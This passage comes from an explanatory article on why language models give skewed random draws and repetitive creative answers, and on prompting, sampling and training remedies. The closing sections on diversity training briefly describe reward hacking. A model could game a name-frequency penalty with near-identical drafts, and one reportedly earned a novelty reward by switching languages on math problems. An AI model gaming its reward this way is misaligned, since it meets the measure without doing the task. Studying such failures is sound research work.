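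String Seed of Thought works with GPT-4o, so Jang and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step algorithms can't repair the fault is too strong. When the model makes up a decimal, it chooses only one or two tokens and tends to stay near the middle of the range. A 24-character string requires many choices, and its total has no obvious middle to aim for.

A seed that the model makes up is only as random as the model's choice of string. If a model writes one string in 20% of its replies, at least 20% of users get the answer that string produces. At a temperature of 0, the same prompt always produces the same string, so the method fails completely.

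Baldelli and colleagues object that such prompts add computation to every request and make the result sensitive to wording. The model does have to write a string and a page of arithmetic to flip a coin. The evidence on wording is mixed. A much shorter version of the prompt worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1 on four of five targets and somewhat worse on the fifth, which had nine options. But when Arabi and colleagues tested methods that require no training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small tuned model, the best one removed only 19% of the error.

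#### Verbalized rejection sampling

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) introduced another prompting method, verbalized rejection sampling, which adapts a classical statistical technique to make models' coin flips less biased. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the prompt gives the model a random value drawn from a different distribution, and the model accepts or rejects it.

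For example, a fair coin can be used to simulate one that lands heads 70% of the time. The procedure accepts every heads but only three sevenths of the tails, about 43%, and requires a new flip after each rejection. Half of all flips are accepted heads and about 21% are accepted tails, so heads make up 70% of the accepted flips.

This method is weak because accepting 43% of the tails is itself a random decision. A model that always accepts tails produces an even split, and one that always rejects them produces only heads. The prompt could include a second random number to decide whether to accept, but a caller who can supply random numbers needs only one, which the model can convert directly into a draw.

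### Describing the odds and letting code draw

All these methods require knowing the odds of each outcome. When a user asks for the answer of a random US voter, those odds have to come from what the model learned in training. The best approach then is for the model to write down a probability for each answer and for code to draw from that list.

Jang and colleagues tested such descriptions on the 100 survey questions they had used for simulated respondents. They asked GPT-4o once per question what share of people would choose each of the five answers. Its estimates were closer to the real survey results than the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents, with an average TV of 0.22 instead of 0.46. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also did better with descriptions than with simulated respondents, with TVs of 0.24 to 0.29 instead of 0.44 to 0.53.

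Descriptions were more accurate than simulated respondents even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with an average TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Jang and colleagues looked at these questions to test whether descriptions do better only where the model has learned the survey results well.

An error of 0.22 is still large. Code can sample perfectly from a description, but the sample can only be as accurate as the description, and nobody can check the description of a group that hasn't been surveyed.

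Models can also fail to describe a distribution that the prompt has specified. Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. The model could correctly name the type and parameters for five of the six common types of distribution they tested, but drawing from its description of the sixth would have meant drawing from the wrong distribution. When the prompt states the odds, the developer should pass them directly to the code.

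Some simulations need an answer from each individual respondent, which a single description can't provide. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the respondent's description appeared in the prompt. This lowered the total variation distance (TV) of GPT-4o's pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words barely helped.

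### Telling the model to be random

Many users try to fix a skewed answer by telling the assistant to be truly random or to avoid its usual bias. Jang and colleagues tested ten ways of prompting GPT-4o on the five targets they had used to compare stages of training. The table gives the average TV.

| What the prompt does | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Makes a plain request | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's measured errors and restates the target | 0.47 |
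| Apologizes for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the errors as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names mode collapse and tells the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Tells the model to reason silently in four steps | 0.43 |
| Has the model write a number from 0 to 1 and convert it | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
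| Asks for the probabilities, from which code then draws | 0.03 |

None of the first eight prompts produced an acceptable sample overall, and some improved results on one target but worsened them on another. Naming the bias cut the total variation distance (TV) on the 70/30 split from 0.30 to 0.125, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on a target that put most of the probability on 1 and 5. Silent reasoning cut the TV on the fair coin from 0.475 to 0.11 but left it at 0.30 on the 70/30 split.

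The last two prompts succeeded because they didn't ask the model for a single draw. The order of lists like the list of 20 is predictable, so code would have to pick an entry at random to get a single draw from it.

Rewording the prompt and shuffling the options works better than any instruction to be random. Misaki and Akiba combined 50 paraphrases of the prompt with random orders of the options, and DeepSeek-R1 did well when the options were meant to be equally likely. It did worse when they weren't, since shuffling removes a preference for a position in the list but doesn't produce odds such as 70 to 30.

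### Why temperature is a poor remedy

Because temperature divides the gap between two answers' logits, making the first answer appear with probability p and the second with probability q takes a temperature of

τ = gap / ln(p/q)

A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o, so the temperature would have to be about 17 (14.75/0.85). At the permitted maximum of 2, the first answer would still be about 1,600 times as likely as the second.

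The right temperature also changes with the request. By the same formula, a choice with odds of 50%, 30% and 20% needed a temperature of about 7 to correct the ratio of its top two answers. Jang and colleagues give a temperature of 56 or more for a target with five uneven options. A user would have to know both the model's logits and the target probabilities to choose the right temperature, and could then draw from the target directly.

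A temperature of 17 would also make invalid tokens together far more likely than the two valid answers. A token whose logit is 30 below the top token's practically never appears at a temperature of 1, but at 17 it would be about 17% as likely as the top token.

Two related settings, top-k and top-p, can't help either, because they only remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Gu and colleagues varied both and never got an acceptable sample.

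Some current models no longer accept a temperature setting. spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (September 2026) quotes the developer guides. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if temperature, top-p or top-k is set to anything but the default. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra lists temperature as unsupported. People who run an open model on their own computers can still set any temperature, and developers who use other models should check the current documentation.

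### Choosing a method

Once the options and odds are settled, an assistant can choose a method as follows.

1. For a password, use a cryptographic generator or send the user to a password manager. For a prize draw, fix the list and the rule in advance and use a public random number. If neither is possible, decline to pick.
2. For any other draw, run code if a tool is available. Use the operating system's random source or a fresh seed, and report exactly what the program returned. If the odds have to come from the model's own knowledge, write them down first and have the code draw from them.
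3. If there is no code tool but the prompt contains a fresh random number, convert it and show the arithmetic.
4. If there is neither, and little depends on the result, write a string of about 24 characters and compute the choice from all of them. This suits large models that can reason before they answer. The assistant should call the result approximately random.
5. If none of these is possible, say so and offer the user a way to make the draw.

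In the last case, the reply can be short: "I can't make a fair draw here. You could number the five names 1 to 5 and roll a die, rolling again if you get a 6." If the user still wants a pick and nothing important depends on it, the assistant can name one and say it is arbitrary.

If a developer wants the reply to contain only a number, the model can't include the string, the arithmetic or a warning. The developer's own software should then make the draw, and the model can write the text around the result.

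## Giving varied names, story drafts and ideas

Code can draw fairly from an existing list. But when a user asks for a café name, a short story or a party idea, the model has to invent the options first, and a tuned model tends to invent the same few.

This leads to two separate faults. The first is repetition within a reply, where the items resemble each other, as when five suggested café names are all puns on "grind". The user sees this at once and can complain. The second is repetition across conversations, where different users get the same items, and no user can notice this from a single reply. If every user gets the same varied list of twenty café names, a thousand new cafés that choose from it will share those twenty names, about fifty cafés to a name.

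People who read many users' answers can more easily notice the similarities. KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* describes how Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, kept seeing the same phrases, and even the same commas, while grading exams for an online course.

Adding "Make all five different" to a prompt may prevent repetition within a reply, but users who send that same prompt may still get the same five names as each other. Answers will vary across conversations only if the conversations themselves differ, for example in a random draw or in details about the user.

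### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model repeats itself across conversations and how similar different models' answers are. From a public collection of real chats, they picked about 26,000 requests with many acceptable answers. They sent 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported 25 of the models in detail.

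To compare replies, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

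Some replies matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Switching to another assistant therefore doesn't guarantee a new idea.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores overstate the repetition. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and often a similar length, so they score high even if their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they had a language model label the core idea of each reply, then compared only replies with different ideas. The median similarity was still 0.70, and 20% of the pairs scored above 0.8. That share was 32% when they separated ideas by clustering the embeddings instead. In one of Jiang and colleagues'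 tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so some excess similarity remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

A comparison with people would help more, but Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the same requests. In their best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river. People have done the same since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

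Counting ideas gives a clearer result than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the metaphor request to 15 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Some replies offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that offered just one, the river's share was 85%. The researchers also computed an effective number of ideas,

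exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Three equally common ideas give exactly 3. The single-metaphor replies gave 1.86, although the models used many different comparisons at least once. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other topics would probably look better.

#### Counting answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind Verbalized Sampling) counts two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. Its judgments matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining pairs, so its counts of different replies are approximate.

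The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which the researchers wrote 100 and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt they collected ten replies in fresh conversations and counted the different ones. They also combined variety with quality in a usefulness score. It assumes that a user who has read one reply asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8:

usefulness = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

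Here k is the number of replies, newᵢ is 1 if reply i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
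| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models in a family mostly gave fewer different answers than smaller ones. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. They consider this a low estimate of human variety, since all eight worked or studied at the same institution.

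When asked five times to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist three times, with small changes in spelling, and Luna Cascade and Luna Mist once each. The eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. GPT-4o's names arguably suit the horse better, but someone who used it to name several horses would soon have trouble telling the names apart.

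#### Newer models

Models still converged strongly on the same answers in 2026. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they picked "serendipity" 41% of the time.

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a much larger test by Cody Collier, who collected 127,918 answers to everyday requests for advice from 65 models made by 30 companies. When the request was for a book that would change the user's life, the answer was *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. When the question was what to study, the answer was computer science 90% of the time. Of the answers that included somewhere to put $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund.

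When Collier also told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer, much as GPT-4o had done with numbers. The answers did change when the models had information that other users wouldn't supply, such as specific details of the user's situation or a random number to choose with.

Neely points out that this is one person's work. Collier used developer interfaces without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or any memory of the user, so answers may vary more in a consumer app that has information about its user. An independent recount of the data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

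ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026) reports a small test that asked 12 AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3, three times each for their most controversial opinion of humans. ModelCompare classed 29 of the 35 answers as the same opinion, that people put belonging before truth. Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) gives a later count of 35 out of 41 answers, from 14 models.

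ModelCompare counted generously, including an answer from GPT-6 Astra about people making convenience look like principle, which has little to do with belonging. The request also asked for the most controversial opinion, which invites a single answer. The test shows that new models from competing companies still produce similar ideas, but its percentages don't measure how often they would repeat a café name or a plot.

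### Asking for variety

The simplest remedy, asking the model to be original, barely increased variety in Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested it with a system prompt that told the model to give each user a novel answer. Paraphrasing the request for each draw helped about as little.

Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording, at least by one measure. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five spread the replies further apart, as measured by the embedding model. Among replies whose idea the labeling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings.

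However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The share of replies that the labeling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to around 40%. Those replies could contain fresh ideas or muddled ones, and nobody rated their quality. A prompt that asks for originality may therefore change the wording more than the ideas.

Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one works much better. This way, the three models that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested gave answers about as varied as those of the eight human writers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher than the people on usefulness.

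But this only prevents repetition within a conversation. If a model always suggests Silver Mist first, Luna Cascade second and so on, every user who asks for eight names gets the same eight. A developer could extend the method by recording the names a service has already suggested and excluding them from later replies. That works for café names, though the list would eventually become too long to fit in a prompt.

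#### Temperature and sampling settings

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p, a sampling method that drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, so developers can raise the temperature with less risk of nonsense. With a fraction of one tenth and a temperature of 2, fewer pairs of replies were nearly identical, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8.

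This result doesn't rule out other remedies that work without training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected, which found that min-p had no advantage in variety over ordinary sampling.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that models kept writing similar story endings even at high temperatures. They traced part of the problem to chat templates, which are the role markers and other special tokens that software adds around each message. A developer who runs an open model could test it with a simpler template, but a person using a chat app can't change the template.

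### Verbalized Sampling

In Verbalized Sampling, the developer asks the model for several candidate answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues offer a system prompt for general use, which instructs the model to sample five responses to each query at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. To get less common answers, the developer can instead ask for responses that each have a probability below 0.10.

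If a user wants only one story, the assistant must then draw one of the five. Suppose the model gives five stories the probabilities 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. These add up to 0.25, so code divides each by 0.25 and draws one story with probabilities of 32%, 24%, 20%, 16% and 8%. If the assistant always showed the first story, users would gain little, since the first item in a batch is usually the least random.

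The method assumes that even a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a different most likely answer for each kind of request. If a user asks for a joke about coffee, the model tells its most likely joke. If the user asks for five jokes, it gives a typical list. If the user asks for five jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical description of a distribution, which Zhang and colleagues argue can approximate what the base model learned. They see this as a way around typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text.

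In one test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 named US states and gave a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Plain requests kept returning states such as California and Texas. The match is good evidence that the model can describe what it learned, but a geography quiz shouldn't choose states by how often they appear in text.

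Zhang and colleagues report that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as plain requests for poems, stories and jokes. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%, and the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Lowering the probability limit increased variety further, so developers can adjust variety even when a model doesn't accept a temperature setting.

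#### Objections to the method

The probabilities may be unnecessary when a user wants a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with asking for all the answers to a question. The table shows coverage scores, in percent, when the models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
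| The same with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Plain request for all answers, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt, in the system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

The original Verbalized Sampling prompt did worse than a plain request in the user's message. Most of GPT-4o's drop seems to come from putting the prompt in the system prompt, because the plain request dropped about as much when it was moved there. Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other. The test measured coverage of known answers, so it doesn't contradict the gains on stories and poems. Still, a user who wants twenty ideas can reasonably start by just asking for twenty.

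Another weakness is repetition across conversations. If the model writes the same five candidates for everyone, a fair draw spreads users over five answers instead of one, which helps a lot with jokes but only a little with company names. Drawing from 50 candidates would help more, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality drops when one reply contains too many, so they spread large numbers of candidates over several requests.

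Writing five answers to show only one also takes more work as the answers get longer. This takes a few seconds for jokes, but most of the work is wasted for long stories. The model can instead propose five one-sentence plots with probabilities, use code to draw one, and write only that story.

### String Seed of Thought for open requests

String Seed of Thought has the model write a random string and compute a choice from it. The method also works when there is no list of options. In that case, the instruction is to use the string to produce one diverse response. Misaki and Akiba tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, taking eight replies per prompt. The table shows results for the 100 prompts that the benchmark's developers wrote, and separately for the naming requests among them.

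| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Usefulness | Naming: different answers | Naming: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 | 7.00 | 6.77 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 | 6.86 | 7.06 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 | 7.57 | 7.75 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 5.92 | 7.57 | 6.62 |

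The string produced the most variety overall, but a temperature of 1.0 had a slightly higher usefulness score and required no extra text. For names, the higher temperature gave as many different answers as the string, and clearly better ones. Someone who can change the temperature should try 1.0 before adding a string.

The string did best on creative writing, with the highest number of different answers (5.90 out of 8) and the highest usefulness. On 1,000 prompts from real conversations, it raised the number of different answers from 3.39 to 5.25 and usefulness from 4.08 to 4.86. Misaki and Akiba compared it only with the plain request on these prompts.

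Paraphrasing helped DeepSeek-R1 more than it helped the three models that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested. The models and starting temperatures differed, so a developer can't assume either result will hold for another model.

For most requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a list of possible answers and used the whole string to pick one. For creative writing, it more often wrote a template with gaps for details such as the setting, and used the string again to fill each gap. A template offers far more combinations than a list of the same length, which may explain the better results on creative tasks.

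Misaki and Akiba argue that an outside random number generator isn't enough for open requests, because something still has to turn the number into a creative answer. The model does have to do the writing, but it can work from a template that code has filled in.

### Five story drafts, step by step

Suppose a user asks for five drafts of a short story about a missed train. The assistant starts by choosing four features that would change the plot or the way the story unfolds, and writes six options for each. The characters' names don't qualify, since the same plot with new names would feel like the same draft.

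| | Main character | Place | What missing the train does | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A retired judge | A desert stop with one bench | Saves a life | Told years later |
| 2 | A ten-year-old girl | Tokyo at rush hour | Costs an inheritance | Told backward |
| 3 | A pickpocket | A border town in 1951 | Starts a friendship | Letters |
| 4 | An off-duty train driver | A seaside resort in winter | Exposes a lie | One conversation |
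| 5 | A groom | A mountain junction in snow | Reunites two enemies | An official report |
| 6 | A court interpreter | A city in a blackout | Leaves someone with a stranger's suitcase | A bystander's account |

Six options for each of four features give 1,296 (6⁴) combinations. For each draft, the assistant draws one option from every column, preferably with code. This example uses the digits of pi as the draws, skipping 0, 7, 8 and 9, so that readers can check it. A real assistant has to make fresh draws, or every user would get the same five combinations.

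| Draft | Draw | Main character | Place | What missing the train does | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 4, 1 | Pickpocket | Desert stop | Exposes a lie | Told years later |
| B | 5, 2, 6, 5 | Groom | Tokyo | Stranger's suitcase | Official report |
| C | 3, 5, 3, 2 | Pickpocket | Mountain junction | Starts a friendship | Told backward |
| D | 3, 4, 6, 2 | Pickpocket | Seaside resort | Stranger's suitcase | Told backward |
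| E | 6, 4, 3, 3 | Court interpreter | Seaside resort | Starts a friendship | Letters |

Drafts C and D are both about a pickpocket and both run backward, so a reader may find them too similar. A simple rule is to redraw whenever two drafts share two or more features. The next four digits, 3, 2, 5 and 2, again give a pickpocket and a story told backward, so they are rejected too. The four after that, 4, 1, 1 and 6, give a story told by a bystander, in which an off-duty train driver misses a train at a desert stop and this saves a life. It shares only the desert stop with draft A, so it replaces D.

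Such overlaps are normal. Two random combinations share at least two features about 13% of the time, and five drafts form ten pairs, so on average 1.3 pairs will overlap this much. An assistant can avoid these overlaps by shuffling each column and giving each draft a different entry. No option then repeats across the five drafts, and each individual draft is still equally likely to get any of the 1,296 combinations.

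Next, the assistant writes each draft from its combination, ideally in a separate request so that one draft's phrases don't carry over into the next. It then compares the finished drafts, because different outlines can still produce similar stories. Three drafts might all open with rain on a platform, or end with the character smiling as the next train arrives. If a reader of one draft would gain little from another, the assistant should draw a new combination and write a new draft, because changing a few words in the old one would leave the plot the same.

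The assistant may also redraw a feature that makes a story impossible. It shouldn't redraw one just because another option seems more natural, since that would bring back the model's usual choices. If the user has asked for a comedy or a female lead, the assistant should keep that feature in every draft and vary the others.

The lists of options limit how much the procedure reduces repetition across conversations. If the model wrote the same 24 options for everyone and gave five drafts to each of a thousand users, every combination would appear about four times. Ten options per feature would allow 10,000 combinations. The model can also base the options on details from the user, such as a hometown or an old job, the kind of information that changed the answers in Collier's test.

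The same steps work for ideas. For a birthday party, the features could be the place, the main activity, the food and who organizes it. If the user wants a single idea, the assistant needs only one draw and can write up the result without showing the table.

### Names that reflect a real population

A novelist may want twenty names for the residents of a Chicago apartment building. The names should be about as common in the list as they are among the people the novelist has in mind. Twenty Sarahs would be unrealistic, but so would twenty rare and striking names, which could result from aiming only for variety.

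The best source is a count of real names, such as the US Social Security Administration's counts of first names by sex and year of birth. The assistant first draws an age and sex for each resident, then uses code to draw a first name with probability proportional to its count for that group. First names and surnames are correlated, since both often reflect a family's background. If the assistant draws them separately from national lists, it will produce too many unlikely pairs. It can reduce this problem by first drawing each resident's background, using figures for the city, and then drawing both names from lists for that background.

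Common names should be missing from many lists. A name held by 2% of the group appears in only about a third of random lists of twenty names, so a model that includes it in every list is overusing it, even though the name is realistic.

The user needs to decide whether names can repeat. Two of the twenty residents may well share a first name, which is right for a simulated census but confusing in a novel. The assistant can replace the second name and tell the user.

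If the assistant has no access to name counts, it can sample names using its own estimates of those counts, but it should describe the result as plausible, not representative.

### Keeping the quality up

Variety is easy to produce if quality doesn't matter. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers on NoveltyBench, 6.74 out of 10, but its usefulness score of 2.81 was below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B gave somewhat fewer different answers and scored much higher on usefulness. A developer who looks only at the number of different answers could choose a model whose answers are varied but not useful.

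The usefulness score also depends on how patient the user is. With a patience of 0, only the first reply counts, and larger models do better. As patience rises, later replies matter more, and the larger models lose their lead because their replies are repetitive. A service that shows ten café names should therefore give variety more weight than a service that shows one.

Choosing the best of many candidates can undo the variety. Suppose a model writes 20 café names and an AI judge scores them, with the best at 8.9 and nine others above 8.5. If the assistant always shows the top name, every user whose list includes the name the judge scores highest will get that name. Drawing at random from the ten names above 8.5 gives each a one-in-ten chance of being shown, with little loss of quality.

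Small differences between such scores mean little. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared them with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when the replies were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. A judge can remove bad drafts, but its ranking of the good ones is a weak reason to keep only one.

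People's ratings also need care, because the most original poem in West and Potts's poetry contests was never the most pleasant one. If a user asks for unusual ideas, the minimum standard should cover qualities such as whether a story makes sense, not how comfortable it is to read.

### When one best answer is better

Variety helps most when users would be worse off if everyone got the same answer. A café owner doesn't want a name that fifty other cafés have. Neely similarly argues that a company that asks the same models as its competitors for strategy advice may get the same list of risks and recommended moves.

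By contrast, if an index fund is the best place for one person's savings, it doesn't become a bad choice because the assistant also recommended it to someone else. Collier's figure of 98% may therefore reflect sound general advice. An assistant that picked investment tips at random for variety would give some users worse ones.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues say that consistency is crucial in high-stakes areas such as healthcare and law. Two people with the same symptoms should get the same advice unless a relevant difference, such as an allergy, calls for a change. The advice shouldn't depend on a random draw.

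Product recommendations fall in between. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the replies that NoveltyBench shows, while the eight people each named a different car. Each person would probably repeat their answer if asked again, so an assistant that always names the same car resembles one person rather than a group. But a buyer mainly needs a car that suits them, so the assistant should ask about budget, passengers and driving habits, or state what it assumed, and choose on that basis. If two cars suit the buyer equally well, it can name both.

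A user can also want variety first and a single answer later. Someone who has received ten titles for a novel may ask which is best, and the assistant should then choose one and give its reasons. Once the user has settled on a title or a character's name, the assistant should keep using it for the rest of the project.

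## Training a model to vary its open-ended writing

When a prompt gives the odds, researchers can train a model by comparing its answers with them. They can't do this for a short story, because nobody can list all the acceptable stories or say how likely each should be. Instead, they reward the model for writing replies that differ from each other. Random letters would easily earn that reward, so the training also needs a separate check on quality.

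Most of these methods compare replies that the model wrote independently to the same prompt. They therefore work directly against repetition across conversations.

### Preferring unusual replies that are good enough

Ordinary preference tuning makes the better of two replies more likely and the worse one less likely. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only the choice of pairs. The model writes many replies, a reward model scores them, and a setting called ρ determines how much of the score range counts as high or low. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%, the high group contains replies that score at least 0.7 and the low group those that score at most 0.3. The method then pairs the most unusual reply in the high group with the most ordinary reply in the low group. With ρ at 0, it pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, as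 ordinary preference tuning often does.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a reply is: how low a probability the model gives it, how rare its words are among the replies, and how unusual another language model judges it to be.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. For each attribute, they divided the number of different values by the number of valid replies, then averaged the three results. The original tuned model scored 24%. Further tuning with ordinary preference training lowered this to 8.5%, while the new method instead raised it to 54%. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between the last two figures.

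The paper's other headline result, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, comes from lists of five story keywords, not from stories. When the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from those keywords, the stories contained about 15% more distinct words than stories based on an ordinarily tuned model's keywords, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, don't select pairs by how unusual they are. They give more weight to pairs whose preferred story is unusual. For a preferred story w and a rejected story l, training minimizes

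−δ · log σ(β · log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β · log(p(l)/p₀(l)))

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Without δ, this is direct preference optimization. The weight δ is the average distance between story w and the other stories for the same prompt, rescaled so that the weights for each prompt average 1. The most typical story usually has a weight of 0, so pairs in which it is the preferred story have no effect on the model.

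The stories came from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same writing prompt and readers vote on the results, so the model could learn from variety that people had produced. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the model's texts became 23% more diverse and their quality scores fell 5%.

One test prompt was about someone who trembles after becoming king. GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the trained model wrote about a bear prince and a family that hunts sea spirits. The trained model also wrote about a couple sheltering from a storm, a story that, judging by the summary, had little to do with the prompt.

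### Penalizing repetition within a group

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to one prompt. Software scores each reply and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, use this setup to penalize a reply by its frequency in the group. They call the method GAPO. When the model picks one of L listed items, and a share f of the group's valid replies name the same item, the reply earns

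reward = 1 − (f − 1/L)

An invalid reply earns −1. If all the replies are valid, 1/L makes no difference, because it is the same for every reply and cancels out when the software subtracts the average.

Suppose a developer applies the same penalty to the heroine's name in eight drafts of a story, six of which call her Elara.

| Heroine | Drafts | Reward (1 − f) | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
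| Elara | 6 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Mara | 1 | 0.875 | +0.47 |
| Ingrid | 1 | 0.875 | +0.47 |

Training makes all six Elara drafts less likely and the other two more likely, however good or bad the drafts are. The model could minimize the penalty by writing one story eight times with the names Elara, Elira, Elora, Alara and so on. Each name would then have a share of one eighth, and every draft would earn 0.875. Since no draft would score above or below the average, training would stop changing the model, even though the stories were otherwise identical.

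Comparing whole texts would be no better, because eight drafts that differ by a single comma would all count as unique. The penalty would have no effect even if all eight named their heroine Elara.

Anschel and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model only to pick one item from a list of 4 to 12. The trained models picked almost evenly from lists in new categories. They also gave more varied answers when there was no list. When asked 500 times to name something in a category, such as a city or a celebrity, Qwen2.5 32B gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24.

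### Deciding which drafts are the same

For stories, the result depends heavily on how training measures the difference between replies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried rewarding a model for four-word sequences that appeared in no other reply. On math problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

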